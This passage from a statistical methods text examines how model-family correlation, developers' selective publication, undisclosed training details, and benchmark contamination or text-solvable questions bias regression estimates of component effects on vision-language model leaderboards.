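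Models released around the same time tend to be similar even across developers, and models in the same family are more similar still because they share a codebase and dataset. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call the resulting problem pseudo-replication in *AI Cartography*, a study of more than 4,000 text-only models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking. Many entries on the leaderboard are modified or merged versions of a few base models, so treating them as independent overstates the precision of the estimates and gives the most common families too much influence.

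A standard formula gives the effective number of entries when families are equal in size:

effective number = entries / (1 + (entries per family − 1) × within-family correlation)

The correlation measures how similar the errors are for two models from the same family. Sixty entries in 12 families of five, with a correlation of 0.7, carry about as much information as 60 / (1 + 4 × 0.7) = 16 independent entries. Expanding each family to 50 models would give 600 entries but raise the effective number only to 17, so adding new families would help far more.

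Analysts should estimate the correlation between models in the same family from their own data. If it were 0.3, the same 60 entries would provide about as much information as 27 independent ones. Zhao and colleagues found that models within a family, such as LLaVA, did not always have similar patterns of results across datasets, so a shared name doesn't guarantee a high correlation.

The formula applies to components that stay the same throughout a family. When a component varies within a family, correlation helps because the shared error cancels out. At a correlation of 0.7, the difference between two models from one family has 30% of the variance of a difference between models from two families. Controlled swaps also benefit from this, but the encoder rarely varies within ordinary families.

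### The base model as a common cause

The most detailed evidence on what models inherit comes from text-only leaderboards. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) analysed the scores of 4,576 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on six benchmarks. The leaderboard's base-model column often names a model that is itself a modified version of another, so they used other columns to trace 3,360 models back to their original base.

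Three weighted combinations of the benchmarks account for more than 95% of the variation across the whole leaderboard. Jin and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for the eight most common base models to test whether the same three combinations apply to every base model. Five of these models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen2 or Qwen2.5 series, had almost identical patterns, differing by at most 0.03 on the paper's distance scale. The other three, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the smallest Qwen2.5 model, were at least 0.23 away from those five.

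Pooling all the models can therefore mislead, even in forecasting. When the researchers hid some scores of models based on Qwen2.5-14B, a method that used only models with that base recovered the hidden scores more accurately than one that used the entire leaderboard, because the larger sample mixed different patterns.

Jin and colleagues treat the base model as a common cause of all of a model's abilities and compare models that share a base. They also propose a causal order among the abilities, from general problem-solving to following instructions to mathematics. That order depends on strong assumptions, including that the same causal structure holds for each of the four bases in the final analysis, while the evidence that bases differ requires much weaker assumptions.

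For vision-language models, the equivalent step is to include an indicator for the exact language backbone instead of its parameter count. This would remove differences in backbone quality when comparing encoders. It only works for backbones that several developers have paired with different encoders, and the regression can no longer estimate the general effect of backbone size. If a backbone appears in only one model family, its effect can't be separated from the family's.

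### What the statistical remedies give up

A case with a known answer is the best test of these remedies. In the example from the start, SigLIP truly added 1.0 point, but its coefficient was 2.4 because SigLIP models more often used a carefully cleaned dataset. Suppose that each family uses the cleaned data for all its models or for none, and that some families include both encoders. The remedies would give these results, apart from chance error:

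| Method | SigLIP coefficient | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary regression | 2.4 | Includes the effect of cleaning |
| Family effects | 1.0 | Ignores components that don't vary within a family |
| Mixed model | Between 1.0 and 2.4 | Assumes family quality is unrelated to components |
| Ridge penalty | Usually below 2.4 | Shrinks real effects as well as false ones |
| Errors clustered by family | 2.4, with a more honest standard error | Leaves the bias in place |
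| Leaving out one family at a time | Around 2.4 each time | Only shows whether one family drives the result |

Family effects work here because the omitted variable is constant within families. If a developer cleaned the data when it switched to SigLIP, the method would fail. Family effects also discard most of the evidence, as they did with Zhao and colleagues' list, and the remaining evidence is more sensitive to coding errors.

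A mixed model assumes that family effects come from a common distribution and pulls each family's estimated effect towards the overall average, so it can still use comparisons between families. With a within-family correlation of 0.7, the estimated effect is 92% of the observed deviation from the average for a family of five models and 70% for a family of one. But if the best developers adopt new encoders first, family quality is related to encoder choice, and some of the bias remains. Adding each family's average use of the encoder as another predictor reduces this bias, but the encoder coefficient then comes from differences within families, which again loses the evidence from comparisons between families.

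Hardy and colleagues fitted mixed models to their leaderboard with terms for architecture, benchmark, contributor, type of post-training, and their combinations. Contributor explained about 9% of the variation, more than architecture or post-training. The researchers warn that "contributor" covers documentation habits and unrecorded differences in training as well as who submitted the model. A regression that includes architecture but not contributor could easily attribute some of this variation to architecture.

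They also allowed the effect of model size to differ between groups, then calculated how reliable the average slope was:

reliability = slope² / (slope² + variance of slopes between groups)

Reliability was 0.53 for ordinary benchmark scores and 0.97 for a general ability factor that the researchers estimated from individual questions. At 0.53, the slopes varied by nearly the size of the average slope. A single size coefficient may therefore be much more meaningful for general ability than for raw scores, at least among text-only models.

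Ridge regression deals with collinearity but not with omitted variables. It adds a penalty for large coefficients:

quantity to minimise = sum of squared errors + penalty × sum of squared coefficients

In the table of eight models, raising E's score from 57 to 61 changed the SigLIP coefficient from 3 to −1. With a penalty of 1, the same change lowers the coefficient only from 2.4 to 1.1. But the penalty also reduces the sum of the encoder and connector coefficients from 6 to about 4.6. Like the prior in Zhao and colleagues' method, the penalty favours small, evenly shared coefficients, so it makes the split between encoder and connector more stable without adding any evidence about what the split should be.

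Clustering standard errors by family accounts for the overlap in information between related entries. The coefficients stay the same, but the standard errors usually grow for components that rarely vary within a family. The method works best with many families of similar size. Zhao and colleagues' list has only 13 families, and Prismatic makes up 55% of the entries, so even clustered standard errors could be too small.

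An analyst can check both coefficients and forecasts by refitting the regression with each model family left out in turn. If a coefficient changes a lot when one family is removed, it depends on that family's developer. Forecasting the excluded family's scores tests how well the equation works for an unfamiliar developer, which is harder than forecasting another model from a family it already includes. In Zhao and colleagues' list, with the DeepSeek labels corrected, removing Prismatic leaves only two models that use SigLIP alone. Both come from DeepSeek, so a regression with family effects could no longer estimate a SigLIP coefficient.

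## Which models and training details are missing from the record

Remedies for collinearity use only the entries and details an analyst already has. Developers train many models that they never submit to a leaderboard, and they often don't say how they trained the ones they do submit. Either gap can bias a coefficient without showing in the regression output.

### How a publication cutoff changes the encoder coefficient

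Suppose that a strong encoder and a strong backbone each add 10 points to a base score of 50, and that scores contain no noise. Developers train one model of each kind but publish only scores of 60 or more:

| Encoder | Backbone | Score | Published? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | Weak | 50 | No |
| Strong | Weak | 60 | Yes |
| Weak | Strong | 60 | Yes |
| Strong | Strong | 70 | Yes |

Across all four models, those with the strong encoder average 65 and those with the weak encoder average 55, so the true effect of the encoder is 10. Among only the published models, the averages are 65 and 60, so the difference falls to 5.

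The published model with the weak encoder has a strong backbone, because it could not have reached 60 without one. Encoder and backbone were unrelated among the models developers trained, but the cutoff makes them look related among the published ones. Adding the backbone to the regression solves the problem here, because the comparison is then between the two models with a strong backbone, which puts the encoder's effect at 70 − 60 = 10.

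This correction depends on knowing how good each backbone is. If the two backbones have the same number of parameters and the analyst records only size, they have identical values in the regression and the coefficient stays at 5.

Noise makes the correction fail even when the analyst knows every component. Suppose developers train each combination twice, with one run scoring 5 points above its expected value and the other 5 points below. Models with one strong part score 55 and 65, so only the 65 appears. Models with two strong parts score 65 and 75, so both appear, with an average of 70. The regression estimates the encoder effect as 70 − 65 = 5, when the true effect is 10. The estimate is too low because models with one strong part passed the cutoff only when they scored above their expected value, and the data don't include that deviation.

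Selective reporting can also exaggerate an effect. Suppose a new encoder is no better than the old one, and runs with either encoder score 55 or 65 with equal probability. If developers publish every run with the old encoder but only the runs that score 65 with the new one, the published scores average 60 for the old encoder and 65 for the new one, so the new encoder appears to add 5 points.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

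The best-documented case of selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data from 2 million of these comparisons and found that developers could test several unreleased variants of a model, see the ratings, and publish only the best.

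From January to March 2025, they traced 27 private variants to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten to Google. They found none from academic laboratories. These counts exclude Arena's separate vision leaderboard, where they identified another 16 Meta variants, bringing Meta's total to 43. Private testing therefore extended to vision-language models, although the vision count covers only Meta.

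To see how much a developer could gain from luck, the researchers submitted the same vision-language model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. It received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena (also known as LMArena), which runs the leaderboard, replied that the uncertainty ranges of the two Aya-Vision-8B ratings overlap. They do, since each extends about 20 points either side of the rating. But the overlap doesn't answer the concern about selection, because a developer who publishes the higher of two noisy ratings benefits from the noise.

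The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues report two simulated gains, about 100 points from ten variants and about 50 points from 20. Arena objects that the simulated gain depends on a spread of scores that the researchers chose arbitrarily. Arena estimates that testing 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain fades to zero as new votes arrive. Arena's figure is more credible as an estimate of luck alone because it accounts for the number of votes, but it doesn't cover real differences between variants, which Arena regards as legitimate improvements.

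Someone choosing a model can accept that argument, since the published variant may really be better. But in a regression, the number of attempts is an omitted variable. If the scores of ten equally good runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best run scores about 1.5 points above their average. If SigLIP developers typically made ten attempts and CLIP developers made one, the SigLIP coefficient would be about 1.5 points too high.

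Arena also denies favouring large companies. It says any developer may test variants if there is capacity. It also says that in early 2025 it evaluated nine unreleased models, including vision models, for Cohere, where several of the paper's authors worked. Fair access wouldn't solve the analyst's problem, because the results for unreleased variants stay private either way. LMArena's policy, updated in September 2025 (LMArena, 2025), still allows multiple variants and lists only publicly available models. It marks a rating as preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release. New votes can remove luck from a published rating but can't restore the missing variants. Publishing every result permanently, as Singh and colleagues recommend, would keep those variants in the record.

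Even a published entry can differ from the model its name suggests. In April 2025, the operators of one leaderboard said that Meta's Llama 4 Maverick entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters, and they then added the released version (Willison, 2025). An analyst who matched the original entry's score to the released model's training details would have used a score that partly reflected extra tuning.

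Nobody appears to have counted the models that developers tested but did not submit to the OpenVLM board. Its toolkit is open source, so a developer can test any number of variants in private before submitting one. Its questions are also fixed, so there are no new votes to correct a lucky score.

### Benchmark choice and self-reported scores

*GardenBench* (2026), a proposal for daily testing of language models, points out that developers who report their own results can publish the tests on which a model does well and leave out the rest. *NVLM* (Dai, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compares NVIDIA's vision-language model with others on nine image benchmarks, and both versions of Meta's Llama 3-V have blanks for three: MathVista, OCRBench and RealWorldQA. Meta had not released the weights at that point, so outsiders couldn't run the missing tests. A regression on the nine-benchmark average would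 exclude both models, although the blanks don't show that their scores were bad.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of benchmarks has only a small effect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' general capability from nine recent benchmarks that at least one major developer had reported, and again from ten that none had. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress at the paper's rate of 0.55 units a year. The difference was not statistically significant (average p = 0.22), but with only 19 benchmarks, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Most of the benchmarks are also text-based, and the comparison can't account for models that developers never released.

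Two parties can report very different scores on the same benchmark. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, *GardenBench* cites scores of 71.8% from Google's Gemini paper and 65.22% from an independent test. Such gaps can arise without selective reporting. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) note that the language model LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 in one report and 48.8 in another because the testers used different evaluation software.

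Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 public results and found that 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark had results from only one party, leaving no other party's score for comparison. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, the results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. The threshold ignores sampling noise and counts differences in either direction, so this doesn't show that developers inflate their scores. For 180 pairings that both a developer and an outside party had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

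These figures mainly describe language models. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) audited vision-language benchmarks with software they had added to VLMEvalKit. They marked the answers of three vision-language models with both a language model and an exact text match. The two methods disagreed on only one model, whose free-form answers the text match couldn't parse. A re-run score can therefore be too low simply because of how a model phrases its answers.

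The OpenVLM board tests every entry with one toolkit, which removes many of these differences. Filling in missing scores with developers' self-reported ones would bring them back. If self-reported scores run 3 points higher, and 40% of SigLIP scores but only 10% of CLIP scores are self-reported, the SigLIP coefficient rises by 0.9 points. Adding an indicator for who ran the test would correct this, provided the gap is about the same for every model.

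### How an undisclosed cause biases a coefficient

The arithmetic of the earlier data-cleaning example applies to any omitted variable:

bias = effect of the hidden variable × its association with the component

To see why, suppose that the score depends on the encoder and on the amount of training data, measured in doublings:

score = b0 + b1 (SigLIP) + b2 (doublings of data) + error

Suppose also that SigLIP models use d1 more doublings than CLIP models on average:

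doublings of data = d0 + d1 (SigLIP) + remainder

Substituting the second equation into the first gives:

score = (b0 + b2 d0) + (b1 + b2 d1) (SigLIP) + new error

A regression without the data column therefore estimates b1 + b2 d1, so its bias is b2 d1. If each doubling of the data adds 3 points and SigLIP models average one more doubling, say 8 million examples against 4 million, the SigLIP coefficient is 3 points too high, and a true effect of 1 point would appear as 4.

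When the regression includes other components, d1 is the difference in data that remains after accounting for them. If larger backbones account for half of SigLIP's extra doubling of data, adding backbone size to the regression cuts d1 to 0.5 and the bias to 1.5 points. The bias would be negative if SigLIP developers used less data.

Dai and colleagues give an example of how hidden differences between models can mislead. People generally saw IDEFICS-80B, which feeds images into its backbone through cross-attention, as well behind LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has a much smaller backbone and an MLP connector. That gap may not be due to cross-attention, because open models also differ in their backbones, encoders and, most importantly, training data. When Dai and colleagues trained both designs with the same parts and data, both were competitive with leading models. The cross-attention version processed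 high-resolution images more efficiently, while the other design was more accurate at reading text.

### What developers disclose

Dai and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers of closed models had not disclosed their architecture, training data or methods. Disclosure doesn't seem to have improved since. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they state the size of their training data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data and computing power were among the topics on which companies disclosed least. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because the researchers added new companies and, according to the index's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025), made several indicators stricter.

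Developers can release a model's weights without disclosing how they trained it. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 on the index, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Most models also come without training code, according to a summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026).

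If a model's weights are open, analysts can usually find its encoder, connector and parameter count in the published files, even if the leaderboard omits them. The files don't show how many training examples the developer used or where they came from, so those columns of the regression are harder to fill in. For a closed model, all of these details may be missing.

The lack of disclosure about language models also affects the vision-language models built on them. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) reports that the index scored Alibaba on Qwen 3, and Yang and colleagues used a Qwen3 model as a backbone in their encoder experiments. A developer that builds on Qwen can publish every detail of its own image training and still not know exactly what data the backbone was trained on.

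Some reports give the necessary details. Dai and colleagues name their backbone and encoder, say they kept the encoder frozen, and list the datasets they used in each stage of training. They also conclude that the quality and variety of the data matter more than its quantity. If they are right, the regression would still omit an important variable even if every developer published how many training examples it used.

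### Training data written by closed models

The source of the text is an important part of data quality. A developer can use a strong closed model to generate captions or answers for training images, then train its own model on the results. The regression's data column counts a million of these captions the same as a million taken from web pages, but their effects may be very different.

As with data cleaning, the SigLIP coefficient would be too high if data from closed models raised scores and SigLIP models used such data more often than CLIP models did. SigLIP models may well have used it more often, because SigLIP is newer than CLIP and developers could only use such data once strong closed models existed.

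If several unrelated teams use the same closed model to write captions, their models may also pick up the same strengths and mistakes. Clustering standard errors by model family would not account for this dependence, so the standard errors could still be too small.

Wan and colleagues' index has separate indicators for the sources of synthetic data, the purpose of that data, and the models from which a new model derives, including any teacher model. An analyst could use these indicators to add a column to the leaderboard data, with "unknown" as a separate value. Treating "unknown" as "no" would group developers that did not disclose this information with those that wrote their own data.

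### Working with undisclosed details

Suppose a regression on 200 leaderboard entries gives a SigLIP coefficient of 4.0 with a standard error of 1.4, and half of the developers don't disclose how much data they used.

The simplest response is to drop the undisclosed models. With 100 entries left, the standard error rises to about 2.0. The coefficient estimated from them is unbiased if, among models with the same components and amount of data, disclosure is unrelated to the score. This holds even if CLIP developers disclose more often than SigLIP developers. But seven of the OpenVLM board's top ten entries lacked even a parameter count, so dropping incomplete entries removes many of the best models. In the four-model example, dropping the model that scored 70 makes the simple encoder difference 5 (60 − 55), the same wrong answer as dropping the one that scored 50.

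Imputation keeps all 200 entries by filling in the missing amounts of training data. Filling them in with the overall average works poorly. Even if disclosure is random, about half the bias from the difference in training data between SigLIP and CLIP models remains, because the filled-in values are the same for both. Multiple imputation is better. It predicts several plausible values for each missing amount from the model's components and score, fits the regression to each completed dataset, and combines the results, so the standard error reflects some of the uncertainty about the missing values. But it usually assumes that developers who don't disclose their data use about as much as those who do and have similar models. If they use four times as much, every filled-in value is two doublings too low.

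Zhao and colleagues' matrix method doesn't solve this problem, because it fills in missing scores, not missing training details. The version with model features uses encoder labels to predict scores, so using those predictions in a component regression would be partly circular.

Bounding replaces one guess with a range. Hua and colleagues' matched models suggested that each doubling of data adds between 0.3 and 1.6 points. If SigLIP models used between zero and two more doublings than CLIP models, the bias is between 0 and 3.2 points, and the encoder effect is between 0.8 and 4.0 points before allowing for chance error. If a doubling could add as much as 3 points, the lower limit falls to −2.0, and the analyst can no longer tell from the data whether SigLIP helps. Because the range depends on the assumed limits, the analyst should say where they came from.

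Sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the whole coefficient. For a coefficient of 4.0, the answer depends on the value of extra data:

| Points per doubling of data | Extra doublings needed | Extra data for SigLIP models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.0 | 1.3 | 2.5 times as much |
| 1.6 | 2.5 | 5.7 times as much |
| 0.3 | 13.3 | About 10,000 times as much |

A gap of 2.5 times is plausible, unlike one of 10,000 times. Readers who disagree about the value of data can each use the row they find credible.

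When the analyst can't name the hidden cause, a more general version of the calculation uses shares of variation. With 200 entries and eight coefficients, a hidden cause would have to explain about 19% of the remaining variation in both encoder choice and score to reduce the encoder coefficient to zero. If a known cause such as backbone size explains much less than 19% of either, the hidden cause would have to be unusually strong.

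Sensitivity analysis seems the most useful of the four for leaderboard data, because it doesn't require the analyst to guess what developers kept secret. Dropping models or imputing their missing values can work well when few values are missing, and bounding is useful when controlled experiments give sensible limits.

A similar calculation works for unpublished models. Suppose the listed SigLIP models average 64 and otherwise comparable CLIP models average 60. If developers had withheld one SigLIP model for every four they listed, and the withheld models averaged 44, the average across all SigLIP models would be 60 and the advantage would disappear. Leaderboards don't record how many models developers withhold, so an analyst can't rule this out from the public data.

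## Whether contaminated or text-solvable benchmarks distort the coefficients

An analyst who knew how every model was trained would still need the scores to mean the same thing for each one. They may not if a model's training data contains the test questions (contamination), if its developer used legitimate data that closely resembles the test, or if the model can answer the questions without the image.

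### How each problem changes the coefficients

If leaked questions add 5 points to every model's score, the constant b0 rises by 5 and the other coefficients stay the same. But models with equal exposure to leaked questions may not gain equal points. If every model has memorised the same 20% of the questions, its score is 20 + 0.8 × (its score on the rest), so every coefficient except b0 shrinks by a fifth.

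If test questions leaked into some models' training data more than others', the leakage is an omitted variable that biases the coefficient of anything correlated with it. If developers who use a dataset with leaked test questions also have more training examples overall, the data coefficient b4 is too high. If they also tend to choose an MLP connector, the MLP coefficient is too high as well. Leaked text in a backbone's own training data raises that backbone's coefficient.

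Training on data that resembles the test has the same effect as contamination, even if no test items leak. It probably favours newer components, because developers have increasingly trained models with the popular tests in mind.

Text-solvable questions cause a different kind of error. The coefficient can correctly estimate a component's effect on the score, but the score doesn't measure only visual skill. Suppose a language model can answer 46% of a benchmark's questions from the text. A backbone that does 10 points better on those questions raises the score by 4.6 points without any improvement in vision. An encoder that does 4 points better on the remaining questions raises it by only 2.2 points. The regression therefore makes the backbone look more important for vision than it is, and the encoder less important.

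### Scores without the image

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, gave 22 language models the questions from six image benchmarks without the images. For 46.2% of the questions in AI2D, the diagram test on the OpenVLM board, and 57.2% of those in ScienceQA, a test of school science, at least six of eight large language models answered correctly. Random guessing would average 18.7% across the six benchmarks, while Qwen1.5-72B averaged 43.6% after seeing two worked examples. These results are from early 2024, and newer models may do better or worse.

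A correct answer without the image can have several explanations. Some questions need only general knowledge, such as the capital of Nebraska, and others contain their own answer. The model may also have memorised the question. To find out how much multimodal training contributes, Chen and colleagues calculated two quantities for 16 vision-language models:

multimodal gain = score with images − score without images

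multimodal leakage = score without images − score of the backbone alone (or zero, if this is negative)

On MMMU, Sphinx-X-MoE scored 44.8 with images and 43.6 without them, a gain of 1.2 from the images. Its language model backbone scored 25.7, which is 17.9 below the score without images, and this difference is its leakage. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 34.4 with images and 29.9 without, the same as its backbone, so it had a gain of 4.5 and no leakage. A leaderboard that lists only scores with images would put Sphinx-X-MoE 10 points ahead, although the images helped it less.

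The leakage figures are often too high, because some backbones refused to answer or used the wrong format. Qwen-7B scored 7.6% on SEED, another of the six benchmarks, where guessing would give 24.3%. With two worked examples it scored 32.6%. Monkey-Chat, which uses this backbone, scored 36.1% without images, so its leakage on SEED falls from 28.5 points to 3.5 if the backbone gets the examples. The averages over all six benchmarks show the same problem:

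| Model | Backbone, no examples | Backbone, two examples | Full model without images | Full model with images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32.7 | 33.0 | 36.7 | 52.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.7 | 34.7 | 37.4 | 55.3 |
| Yi-VL-6B | 30.2 | 37.7 | 40.4 | 55.9 |
| Yi-VL-34B | 36.3 | 40.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 |
| Monkey-Chat | 25.3 | 35.4 | 39.5 | 60.4 |
| Sphinx-X-MoE | 29.5 | 38.7 | 43.7 | 60.1 |

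When the comparison uses two examples, average leakage drops from about 14 points to 4 for Monkey-Chat and 5 for Sphinx-X-MoE. I think this comparison is fairer, since multimodal training also teaches a model how to format its answers. The remaining points could come from memorised questions or from ordinary learning on similar data.

The table also shows how much of a backbone effect can come from text alone. Moving from the smaller to the larger LLaVA-1.5 adds 3.1 points with images but only 0.7 without, so most of the improvement depends on the image. In Yi-VL, the larger backbone adds 2.4 points with images and 1.7 without, so about 70% of the improvement remains without images. Because these shares differ so much, an analyst can't correct backbone coefficients by subtracting a fixed fraction.

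Text-solvable questions may also explain part of the link Li and colleagues found between text and image scores on the leaderboard. Their image average includes AI2D and MMMU, which contain such questions, so it may partly measure how well models answer from text alone.

### Overlap between training and test images

Researchers can search public training data for test images. In *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) compared four open training collections with the images from 66 benchmarks, using a network that recognises copied images. They flagged a training image if its similarity to any test image was at least 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical. They flagged 1.02% of the images in FineVision, their own collection of 24 million samples, and between 2.15% and 3.05% in three earlier collections.

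They then trained the same 460-million-parameter model on each collection, with and without the flagged images. Removing the images lowered the average score on 11 benchmarks by 1.6 points for FineVision and by 2.7 to 3.7 points for the others. This is a controlled comparison of training data, but the drops don't measure leakage alone. Some flagged images are charts that share a template with a test chart but show different numbers, so removing them also removes useful training data. The flagging method also misses some real copies, such as certain hand drawings.

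The FineVision model led the others by 5 to 14 points before the removal, and the removal widened its lead by 1 to 2 points. FineVision is the largest of the four collections, so contamination had reduced the larger dataset's measured advantage, which would make b4 too low. The bias can therefore go either way, depending on whether leaks raise scores more for models trained on large or small datasets. The share of flagged images is only a rough guide to exposure. FineVision has the lowest share but the most flagged images, about 176,000, because it is so much bigger.

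Wiedmann and colleagues released FineVision with the flagged images still in it, because a match doesn't prove contamination. If a developer reports only that a model was trained on FineVision, the analyst can't tell whether those images were included.

Test images in an encoder's training data seem to matter much less. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, checked CLIP's training data against 35 test datasets. They found no overlap for nine of them, and overlap changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1% on only seven. One reason is that the text accompanying a duplicate often didn't give the answer, such as the location in a test of where photographs were taken.

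Two newer studies also found small or undetectable effects. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions for Visually Grounded Understanding* (2026), which trains models to match images with captions, found 15 of its 25,417 test images in the training data. Removing them changed average scores by at most 0.02 points. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) found that many X-rays in one test came from sources close to those of a public training collection, but models didn't assign detectably higher probability to the correct answers for the overlapping images.

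None of these three studies measured leaderboard scores of vision-language models built on a contaminated encoder, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that leaks matter most when the answer is leaked along with the image or question. The combined model's training data and the backbone's training text are therefore bigger concerns than the encoder's training images.

### Detecting leaks from a model's answers

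For most leaderboard entries, nobody outside the developer can search the training data. Song, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, instead looked for signs of memorisation in the answers of 12 vision-language models on five datasets. For multiple-choice questions, they moved the correct answer to a different position, which should lower the score of a model that has memorised the original order. For captions, they hid a keyword and asked the model to guess it, then repeated this after translating the caption into Chinese and back. A model that can guess the keyword only in the original wording has probably seen that caption before.

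They checked the method by leaking test questions into the training data. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 61.4% on ScienceQA without the leak and about 70% after they added 1,340 of the test questions, whether the questions came early, in the middle or late. When they moved the correct answers, the contaminated models scored about 67%, compared with 61.5% for the clean one. The method detected the leak, but the 3-point drop was much smaller than the 9 points the leak had added, so an analyst can't remove contamination from a score by subtracting the drop.

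Small drops are also hard to tell from noise. Song and colleagues count a fall of 0.2 points as minor contamination. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell by 5.3 points on 2,000 questions from ScienceQA's training set, with a standard error of roughly 1.1 points. Chance is unlikely to explain that fall, but it could easily explain LLaVA-1.5-7B's fall of 1.1 points on the same questions. On MMStar, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues designed to require the image, nine of the 12 models did better after the change in answer order, so models evidently respond to the position of an answer for reasons other than memory.

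To see whether leaks could come from the backbone, Song and colleagues asked six language models to answer MMStar questions without the images and told them to say so if they didn't know. Accuracy ranged from 3.4% for Yi-6B to 25.6% for LLaMA2-7B. Song and colleagues suggest that some backbones had seen the questions in their original training. This is plausible, but guessing on MMStar gives 24.6%, so guessing could explain LLaMA2-7B's score unless the instruction prevented it. They report a check that the instruction does suppress lucky guesses. They also say that vision-language models tend to show more signs of leakage when their backbones score higher, but the correlation across the six backbones in their table is only about 0.4.

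### Training on data that resembles the test

Song and colleagues also trained a model on 2,000 questions from ScienceQA's training set, which was published for that purpose. Test accuracy rose from 61.4% to 64.3%, and moving the correct answers lowered it by only 0.5 points. Such training can hardly be detected as a leak, and most developers would regard it as normal practice, but it still gives a model an advantage over one that was not trained on these questions.

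Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured this advantage for text-only models with a regression much like the one for leaderboards. They took 56 language models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and fitted:

accuracy = guessing accuracy + α × max(0, log(training compute) − threshold) + θ × (1 if the model is newer) + error

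The middle term allows for models too small to do better than guessing. "Newer" means trained after November 2023, around when developers began to report using instruction data and question-and-answer formats in early training. The coefficient θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones with the same training compute.

θ was initially 7.3 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19.1 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it again, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both coefficients fell to 0.5 points and were no longer statistically significant. This suggests that θ had mostly measured preparation for the test rather than better use of compute by newer designs. R-squared was above 0.9 even before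 the adjustment, so a good fit does not rule out this problem.

Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers fine-tuned some of the older models on the task data. These models scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 higher on GSM8K than the same models without fine-tuning, slightly more than the original gaps, and fine-tuning both groups again removed the difference. The second experiment used ARC and HellaSwag, two benchmarks on which newer models had no significant advantage. When the researchers presented the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, newer models did much better than older ones. Memorised questions can't easily explain an advantage that appears only when the format changes.

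If SigLIP models on a vision-language leaderboard tend to be newer, the SigLIP coefficient could include the benefit of newer models' preparation for the benchmarks.

It is unclear whether anyone has used this adjustment to compare vision-language models. Tiong, Zhao and colleagues (2024) did part of the work in *What Are We Measuring When We Evaluate Large Vision-Language Models?*, while studying which skills different tests have in common. They fine-tuned four models (BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl) on each of 23 tasks and tested each fine-tuned model on 29 tasks. They then rescaled the scores so that 0 is the model's score before fine-tuning and 1 is its score after the most helpful training task.

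The length of the answers in the training task had a surprisingly large effect. These are the average results for training and test tasks with short answers (one to three words) and long ones (more than 40 words):

| Training task | Test with short answers | Test with long answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short answers | −0.03 | −0.85 |
| Long answers | −0.90 | −0.26 |

One model did much worse on short-answer tests after fine-tuning on long answers, although its components were the same. Some of these tests accept only an exact match, so a correct answer in a longer sentence counts as wrong. If a connector is popular with developers who train on short answers, a leaderboard regression would therefore overestimate its effect on short-answer benchmarks and underestimate it on free-form ones such as MMVet.

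### What each fix fails to remove

No single fix deals with all three problems:

| Fix | What it corrects | What it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subtracting image-free scores | Correct answers that don't need the image | Answers memorised together with the image; preparation for the test |
| Fresh or private test questions | Leaks of older questions | Preparation for the test; text-solvable questions |
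| Separate regressions by benchmark type | Averages that hide different effects | All three problems within each type |
| Fine-tuning every model on the same task | Most differences in preparation | Memorised test questions; text-solvable questions |

Subtracting image-free scores also penalises strong backbones. Suppose two models can each answer half of the questions from the image, while one can answer 20% from the text alone and the other 60%. If success from the text is independent of success from the image, the models score 60% and 80% with images. Their gains are then 40 and 20 points, even though their visual skill is equal. Dividing each gain by the percentage of questions the model misses without images gives the same result for both (40/80 and 20/40). But this correction assumes independence and requires running every model twice.

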